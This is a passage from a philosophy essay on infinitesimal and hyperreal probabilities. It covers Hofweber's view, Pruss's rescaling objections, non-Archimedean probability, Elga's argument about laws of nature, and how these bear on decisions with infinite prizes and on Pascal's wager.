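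Mancosu and Massas come closer to an exact answer. They assume the generalised continuum hypothesis, which says that no size lies strictly between the size of an infinite set and that of the set of all its subsets. Under this assumption, they prove that some field of a given size has a regular measure on all sets of outcomes exactly when that size is greater than the number of outcomes. This confirms Hofweber's view that size is the only real obstacle, but it too shows only that some field of each such size works. That is enough for his reply to Pruss, though his revised axioms need a small correction. A field should count as suitable if it admits a regular measure on the events, not simply if it is big.

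### Adding up infinitely many chances

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers' non-Archimedean probability theory specifies how the chances of infinitely many tickets add up to 1, which finite additivity does not. It starts from finite sets of outcomes. In a fair lottery, the chance that an even-numbered ticket wins, given that the winner belongs to some finite set of tickets, is the proportion of even-numbered tickets in that set. The theory defines the unconditional chance as a limit of these proportions as the finite sets grow to include every ticket.

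This is closer to Kolmogorov's theory than it may appear. The three authors show that, given his other axioms, countable additivity is equivalent to a similar principle, that an event's probability is the limit of its probabilities conditional on larger and larger events that together exhaust the sample space. They change the kind of limit. With an ordinary limit, the chance of ticket 7 would be the limit of 1/n, which is 0. Their limit is a hyperreal number that preserves more information about the proportions. Two patterns of proportions yield the same number if they agree on a large collection of finite sets, where an ultrafilter classifies every collection as either large or negligible. They require that for each ticket, the finite sets containing it form a large collection. The proportion for ticket 7 is positive in every set that contains it, so its chance is positive too.

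The same limit defines infinite sums. Every ticket has weight 1, and the sum of all the weights is an infinite number, α. The chance of a set of tickets is the sum of their weights divided by α. A single ticket has chance 1/α, and the set of all tickets has chance α/α, or 1. In general, for any collection of mutually exclusive events, however large, the chance that one of them occurs is the sum of their chances. The authors call this perfect additivity.

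These sums do not always agree with ordinary ones. The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … ordinarily adds up to 1, but if our finite sets are the runs of tickets from 1 to n, the partial sums are 1 − 1/2ⁿ and the new sum is 1 − 1/2ᵅ, slightly less than 1. The new sums also depend on the choice of ultrafilter, which ordinary sums do not require. Still, they obey the usual rules of algebra and let one calculate the chance of an infinite set from the weights of its members, so it seems too harsh to object that additivity is easy to achieve if one may redefine addition. They also supply much of the technical work that Hofweber left unfinished.

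### Comparing chances in different fields

Suppose a ticket in the infinite lottery has an infinitesimal chance ε of winning in one hyperreal field, and a dart has an infinitesimal chance δ of hitting a particular point in another. Both fields contain the real numbers, so we can compare a chance of 1/3 in one with a chance of 1/2 in the other. But neither field's ordering ranks its infinitesimals against the other's, so the orderings don't determine which event is more likely. Rounding ε and δ to the nearest real number makes both 0, which discards the differences Hofweber wants to measure.

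Careless comparisons can also give absurd results. In 2014 Pruss considered a fair lottery on the natural numbers in which each ticket has an infinitesimal chance ε. Suppose a second fair lottery has tickets numbered from 1 to M, where M is an infinite whole number from a hyperreal system and is much smaller than 1/ε. The second lottery includes every ticket in the first and more. Yet the obvious chance for each ticket is 1/M, which is much greater than ε, so adding tickets seems to have improved every ticket's chance.

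Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers reply that the two values come from different theories, and that a meaningful comparison needs a single measure covering all the events. Their theory can provide such a measure for the tickets from 1 to M, with values in a newly constructed field. On this measure, each ordinary ticket's chance of winning is lower than its chance conditional on some ordinary ticket winning, so adding tickets lowers the chances, as it should.

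Hofweber can say the same about the ticket and the dart. He can treat the draw and the throw as one process, in which each outcome consists of a ticket and a point. Some regular measure assigns every set of these pairs a value in a hyperreal field. Under that measure, the ticket is more likely than the point, less likely, or equally likely, so flexible measurement need not leave chances incomparable.

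Fairness, independence and finite additivity don't determine whether a given ticket is more likely than a given point, even though there are more points on the board than tickets in the lottery. The method of finite pools shows why. Suppose we make every combination of a ticket from one finite pool and a point from another equally likely. If there are more tickets than points in the pools, each ticket has a lower chance than each point, and if there are more points, each ticket has a higher chance. We can therefore add either ranking to the list of demands and still satisfy every finite selection from it. So some regular measures on the combined process make the ticket more likely, and others make the point more likely.

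Hofweber thinks that a measurement must fit what it measures, so he could hold that facts about the lottery and the dart determine the right ranking. He would then have to say what those facts are, since the fairness of the two processes is not enough to determine it. Or he could hold that there is no fact about which outcome is more likely. But then he would have to accept that some infinitesimal chances are incomparable. That would weaken his advantage over Easwaran's ordering by inclusion, whose problem was that it could not rank one ticket against two others.

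## No hyperreal field is privileged: consequences for physical chance and for decisions

The fairness of an infinite lottery doesn't determine how a ticket's chance compares with the chance of hitting a given point on a dartboard. Several critics of infinitesimal probability argue that nothing determines the ticket's own chance either. There are many hyperreal fields, and within a single field many regular measures differ only by infinitesimals. No physical fact seems to single out one field or measure. If none does, a ticket can't have a particular infinitesimal as its chance in the way that a die has a 1/6 chance of landing on four.

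Sylvia Wenmackers and Leon Horsten have constructed hyperreal measures for the fair lottery on the natural numbers. Kremer (2014) explains in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries* that each measure depends on which sets of natural numbers an ultrafilter counts as large. The proportion of odd numbers among the first n tickets is exactly 1/2 if n is even, and 1/2 + 1/(2n) if n is odd. Every ultrafilter counts either the even values of n or the odd values as large, and the lottery provides no basis for preferring one to the other. So, depending on the ultrafilter, the chance that an odd-numbered ticket wins is either exactly 1/2 or 1/2 plus half the chance of a single ticket.

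Kremer points out that some sets are far more indeterminate than this. In an example due to Timber Kerkvliet, the set contains tickets 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, 64 to 127 and so on. It includes 21 of the first 31 tickets but only 21 of the first 63. As the tickets continue, the proportion keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3, and the set's chance can be close to either, depending on the ultrafilter. This disagreement arises because we want a chance for every set of tickets, not because we use infinitesimals. If we round every value to the nearest real number, we get real-valued, finitely additive measures that disagree about the set just as much. Infinitesimals raise a separate problem about the chance of a single ticket.

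### Naming a field and fixing a chance

Elga's *Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature* (2003) raises the problem for David Lewis's account of laws. On this account, the laws belong to the system that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit, where a system's fit is the chance it assigns to the actual course of history. Suppose a coin is tossed forever and a tenth of the tosses land heads. A system that gives heads a chance of 1/10 on each toss should fit better than one that gives it 1/2. With real-valued chances, however, both systems assign the actual sequence a chance of 0.

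Elga proves that infinitesimals don't provide a way to rank the two systems. For any real-valued measure that gives every single history chance 0, and any positive infinitesimal, there are two regular hyperreal measures within an infinitesimal of the original, one that gives every history a chance greater than the chosen infinitesimal and one that gives every history a smaller chance. So a version of the 1/2 system can fit better than a version of the 1/10 system, whatever the coin does. Hofweber doesn't need Lewis's account of laws, but the theorem still shows that regularity and agreement with real-valued chances do little to constrain the chance of a single outcome.

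In 2003, Alan Hájek called infinitesimal probability assignments "ineffable", because we cannot say which infinitesimal a proposition receives. Easwaran turns this into an argument about credences:

1. The physical facts fix a person's credences, and they do so through a function whose existence does not depend on the axiom of choice.
2. Real numbers can describe all physical quantities.
3. Without the axiom of choice, standard set theory cannot prove that any function takes real numbers as inputs and gives infinitesimals as outputs.
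4. So nobody has infinitesimal credences in ordinary propositions.

Hofweber can reject step 2. If chances are basic physical quantities and some of them are infinitesimal, then real numbers do not describe all physical quantities. Easwaran acknowledges in a footnote that hyperreal chances of Hofweber's kind could make hyperreal credences possible. His argument therefore can't refute Hofweber without assuming what is in dispute, but it does show that chance would have to be an unusual physical quantity.

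The charge of ineffability is also too strong. In 2004, Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah used the axiom of choice to define a particular hyperreal field. Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals*, add that for some sizes there is only one sufficiently rich field up to isomorphism, meaning that any two have the same structure. *Evaluating the Infinite* likewise notes that if the continuum hypothesis holds, the standard hyperreals have the same structure whichever ultrafilter is chosen. But we can specify a field without knowing which of its infinitesimals is the chance of ticket 7. Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, accepts that one can specify a field but argues that the choice of a value within it remains arbitrary.

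### Rescaling the infinitesimals

Every chance in a hyperreal field is the sum of a real number, its standard part, and a remainder that is infinitesimal or zero. Pruss keeps the standard part and multiplies the remainder by a positive real number α:

P_α(A) = st(P(A)) + α × (P(A) − st(P(A)))

If α is 2, a chance of ε becomes 2ε, 1/2 + 3ε becomes 1/2 + 6ε, and 1/3 stays the same. The result is still a probability measure. It is finitely additive because the standard and infinitesimal parts of chances add separately. It is also still regular, because a positive chance either has a positive standard part, which no infinitesimal change can cancel, or is itself infinitesimal and stays positive when multiplied by α. The same reasoning applies to the difference between two chances, so rescaling never changes which of two events is more likely.

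Doubling the infinitesimals also doesn't change the ranking of gambles with real-valued payoffs. To find a gamble's expected value, we multiply each payoff by its chance and add the results. If each ticket has chance ε of winning, a bet that pays 10 if ticket 7 wins is worth 10ε, and a bet that pays 3 if ticket 1, 2 or 3 wins is worth 9ε. Doubling the chances makes these values 20ε and 18ε, so the first bet still ranks higher. Pruss proves that the ranking stays the same for all gambles with finitely many real payoffs, including when they are compared conditional on any event with positive chance.

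Rescaling disturbs exact independence. If two independent events each have chance ε, the chance of both is ε². Doubling turns this into 2ε², but the product of the doubled chances is 4ε². A second theorem by Pruss avoids this problem. In a rich enough field, one can rearrange the hyperreals so that every real number stays in place, some infinitesimals move, and all sums and products still hold. Such a rearrangement can move ε to 2ε or to ε², because no statement about addition, multiplication and particular real numbers is true of one positive infinitesimal and false of another. So settling every comparison between events and every case of independence doesn't settle the value of an infinitesimal chance.

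Pruss uses two spinners to test whether the physical mechanism determines which infinitesimal is the chance of an outcome. One reports the angle at which it stops, while the other reports double that angle, subtracting 360 degrees if necessary. Both appear to be perfectly uniform. But if each stopping angle has chance ε, the doubling spinner reports 90 degrees with chance 2ε, because it does so when it stops at either 45 or 225 degrees. So knowing that a spinner is uniform is not enough to determine the infinitesimal chance of each angle it reports.

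### Do the rescaled measures count?

Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes*, answer the spinner example by giving each spinner an infinite whole number of equally spaced stopping points, with twice as many for the doubling spinner. The doubling spinner then has two ways to show 90 degrees, each half as likely as before, so its chance of doing so matches the ordinary spinner's. But a single spinner could have two displays, one showing the angle and the other its double. The same spin determines both readings, so we can't use more stopping points for one display than for the other. The doubling display is then twice as likely as the other to show 90 degrees, although both displays look uniform. The mechanism fixes the ratio between these two chances, but not the size of either.

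Bottazzi and Katz accept Pruss's theorems but object that the rescaled measures are external. Nonstandard analysis, which Abraham Robinson built on the hyperreals, distinguishes internal sets and functions, which share the first-order properties of ordinary ones, from external ones, which need not. For example, every non-empty set of natural numbers with an upper bound has a largest member, and the same is true of internal sets of whole numbers in the extended number system. In that system, any infinite whole number is an upper bound for the ordinary natural numbers, but they have no largest member, so they form an external set.

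Rescaling causes a similar failure. Suppose a lottery has H tickets, where H is an infinite whole number, and each ticket has chance 1/H. An internal measure lets us add all H chances, and the sum is 1. If we double each ticket's chance, the sum is 2, although the rescaled measure still gives the whole lottery chance 1. Bottazzi and Katz conclude that the rescaled measures are inferior, and that once we have chosen the H tickets, only one internal measure treats them all equally.

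We can exclude Pruss's rescaled measures, but that leaves the choice of H open. We can model the lottery on the natural numbers by extending its list of tickets to H or to 2H. Each extended list has an internal uniform measure, which gives a regular measure on the original tickets. Ticket 7 has chance 1/H in the first model and 1/(2H) in the second, so we still have no way to tell how likely it is. It is also unclear why physical chances should respect the distinction used to exclude Pruss's measures, since that distinction belongs to a mathematical framework.

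In their later history of the subject, Bottazzi and Katz argue that the usual assumptions about a fair spinner don't determine a unique real-valued model either. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects hyperreals only because the choice of model isn't unique. But if equal arcs have equal chances, every real-valued model gives a tenth of the circle a chance of 1/10 and a single point a chance of 0. These models can differ over irregular sets that have no well-defined length, while hyperreal models can differ over single points, the events for which Hofweber wanted a finer measure.

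### Numbers as tools of measurement

Hofweber's view that numbers are tools of measurement suggests a better reply. A table's length is 2 in metres and about 6.6 in feet, but these numbers depend on the choice of unit. The facts about the table's length itself are those that hold on both scales, such as its being twice as long as another table. Hofweber could say that the rescaled measures are likewise different ways of representing the same chances. They all give ticket 7 a greater chance than a contradiction, the same chance as ticket 8, and half the chance of tickets 8 and 9 together.

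This answers much of the objection. We don't need a physical fact that makes the ticket's chance ε instead of 2ε, just as we don't need one that makes the table's length 2 instead of 6.6. The argument against real numbers is also unaffected, since every regular measure gives ticket 7 a higher chance than a contradiction. But switching from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same factor, whereas Pruss's rescaling changes the infinitesimals and leaves the real numbers unchanged. The ratio of a ticket's chance to certainty therefore differs from one measure to another. On this reply, there is no fact about that ratio except that it is positive and smaller than every 1/n. Hyperreal values then contain more information than chance does, as Easwaran complained.

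Pruss makes this complaint about objective probability directly in *The impossibility of generating comparative probabilities from primitive conditional probabilities*. He wants a model that captures all the fundamental facts about chance and adds nothing else. Real numbers leave some of these facts out. A fair spinner seems 1.6 times as likely to stop at a multiple of five degrees as at a multiple of eight, because there are 72 of the first and 45 of the second, but both events get probability 0. Hyperreals can capture the difference, but using them requires the arbitrary choices described above.

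The same paper also raises a problem for Easwaran's proposal to compare events by their conditional probabilities. Pruss proves that no rule based only on conditional probabilities and relations between sets can always produce a regular ranking of all events. Even if we allow some events to go unranked, such a rule cannot count the two halves of a circle as equally likely on a natural model of the fair spinner. One could keep real-valued probabilities and add a separate ranking of events, but Pruss finds this inelegant. Since the alternatives have their own problems, it may be acceptable for a measure of chance to include some surplus information, provided that it does no harm.

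### Infinite prizes

The surplus does no harm when all payoffs are real numbers, because Pruss's theorem guarantees that the rescaled measures rank the gambles in the same way. The theorem doesn't extend to infinite payoffs. Suppose a ticket has an infinitesimal chance ε of winning a prize worth 1/ε. Its expected value is 1, so it isn't worth buying for 1.5. If we rescale by 2, the chance is 2ε and the expected value is 2, so the ticket is worth buying at that price. Two measures that rank all gambles with real payoffs in the same way can therefore differ on whether to buy this ticket.

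One might reply that the value of an infinite prize is as unsettled as the chance of winning it. Decision theorists often use preferences to assign values to prizes. A prize is worth 1,000 units to someone who is indifferent between receiving one unit for certain and having a 1/1,000 chance of the prize. Similarly, if someone is indifferent between one unit and winning an infinite prize if ticket 7 is drawn, the prize is worth 1/ε when we call the ticket's chance ε, and 1/(2ε) when we call it 2ε. The gamble is worth 1 either way, so the advice about the price of 1.5 stays the same. More generally, applying one of Pruss's rearrangements of the hyperreals to both the chances and the payoffs preserves every comparison of expected values, because it preserves sums, products and order.

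This reply works for people who already know how much they would pay for the gamble. But then the infinitesimals only record their preferences and can't help anyone still deciding what to pay. The reply is also less convincing if the prize's value doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, as one might think is true of saving infinitely many lives.

Pruss considers whether a benefit enjoyed every day for eternity could provide an independent standard. He answers that no infinite hyperreal whole number M counts those days. There are uncountably many hyperreal whole numbers from 1 to M, whereas we can number the days 1, 2, 3 and so on. Bottazzi and Katz think that one can still use such a number, as with Williamson's coin tosses. But then the value of the benefit depends on which number someone chooses.

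The abstract of *Infinitesimal Chances* doesn't mention decisions, but the problem bears on Hofweber's view if the Principal Principle extends to infinitesimal chances. A person offered the infinite prize should then match her credence to the ticket's chance, and whether she should pay 1.5 depends on which infinitesimal that chance is. If the different measures only represent the same chance in different ways, no fact settles which infinitesimal it is. Hofweber would have to accept either that there is sometimes no right answer about what to pay, or that one measure is correct even though nothing we know of makes it so.

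### Pascal's wager

Pascal argued that if God might exist and the reward for belief is infinite, one should wager on God. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, set this out as an expected utility calculation. Multiplying any positive real probability that God exists by infinity gives infinity, which exceeds the expected utility of any option with only finite payoffs. The probability here is a credence, since no chance process determines whether God exists. Hofweber's thesis therefore doesn't directly bear on the wager, but regularity for credences does, and a lottery with an infinite prize would raise the same difficulty for chance.

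An atheist can avoid Pascal's conclusion by giving God's existence probability 0, a response for which Hájek and Jackson cite Graham Oppy. Regularity rules this out for anyone who thinks that God might exist. Similarly, if chances are regular, someone who could win an infinite prize can't dismiss it on the grounds that their chance of winning is 0. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory infinity-obsessed if it ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, above any certain finite payoff. Someone who accepts regularity and wants to avoid this obsession may hope that the chance of an infinite payoff is infinitesimal.

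Pascal left room for this response by restricting his argument to cases where there are not infinitely many chances of losing for each chance of winning. To assess the response, we need an infinite utility that we can multiply by an infinitesimal, so we treat the reward as an infinite hyperreal number. This also avoids Hájek's objection to the original argument, that if the reward is ∞, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager on God has the same infinite expected utility as wagering outright. With a hyperreal reward, the coin toss is worth only about half as much.

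But it isn't enough to say that the probability of God's existence is infinitesimal. Suppose it is ε:

| Value of the reward | Expected value from the reward |
|---|---|
| 1/√ε | √ε, which is infinitesimal |
| 1/ε | 1 |
| 1/ε² | 1/ε, which is infinite |

All three rewards are infinite, yet the gambler's chance at the first is worth less than a penny, while the chance at the last is worth more than any finite sum. Doubling ε makes an important difference only for the middle reward. The rearrangements in Pruss's second theorem can change the verdicts on the other two as well, because they can replace ε with a much larger or smaller infinitesimal, such as √ε or ε³. An atheist who relies on an infinitesimal probability therefore needs a reason to think that it is small enough for the reward in question, and Pascal's defender needs a reason to think that it is large enough.

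### Very large finite prizes

The answer is clear when the prize is finite, because an infinitesimal chance of any real-valued prize is worth less than every positive real number. This matters for a version of Pascal's wager that replaces the infinite reward with a very large finite one. Hájek and Jackson point out that the argument has only finitely many potential readers, so one of them has the smallest positive credence in God, and a sufficiently large finite reward would persuade even that reader. This is right if that credence is a real number, but no finite reward is large enough if it is infinitesimal.

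Most very small chances are not infinitesimal, however. A chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is an ordinary positive real number, larger than 1/n when n is 10¹⁰¹. If the prize is 10¹⁰³ lives, the expected number of lives saved is 1,000. Beckstead and Thomas describe a series of deals, each of which multiplies the number of happy years on offer by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by 0.1 per cent. Each deal looks like an improvement, but after about 230,000 deals the probability has fallen to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. It never becomes infinitesimal, however many deals one accepts. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, discusses a similar case, in which expected value theory favours speculative research over malaria prevention even if spending the money on malaria would save a billion lives.

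Hofweber's theory gives no reason to ignore such prizes. A rule of disregarding all chances below some threshold would need its own defence, and that defence could not be that these chances are zero or infinitesimal, because they are neither.
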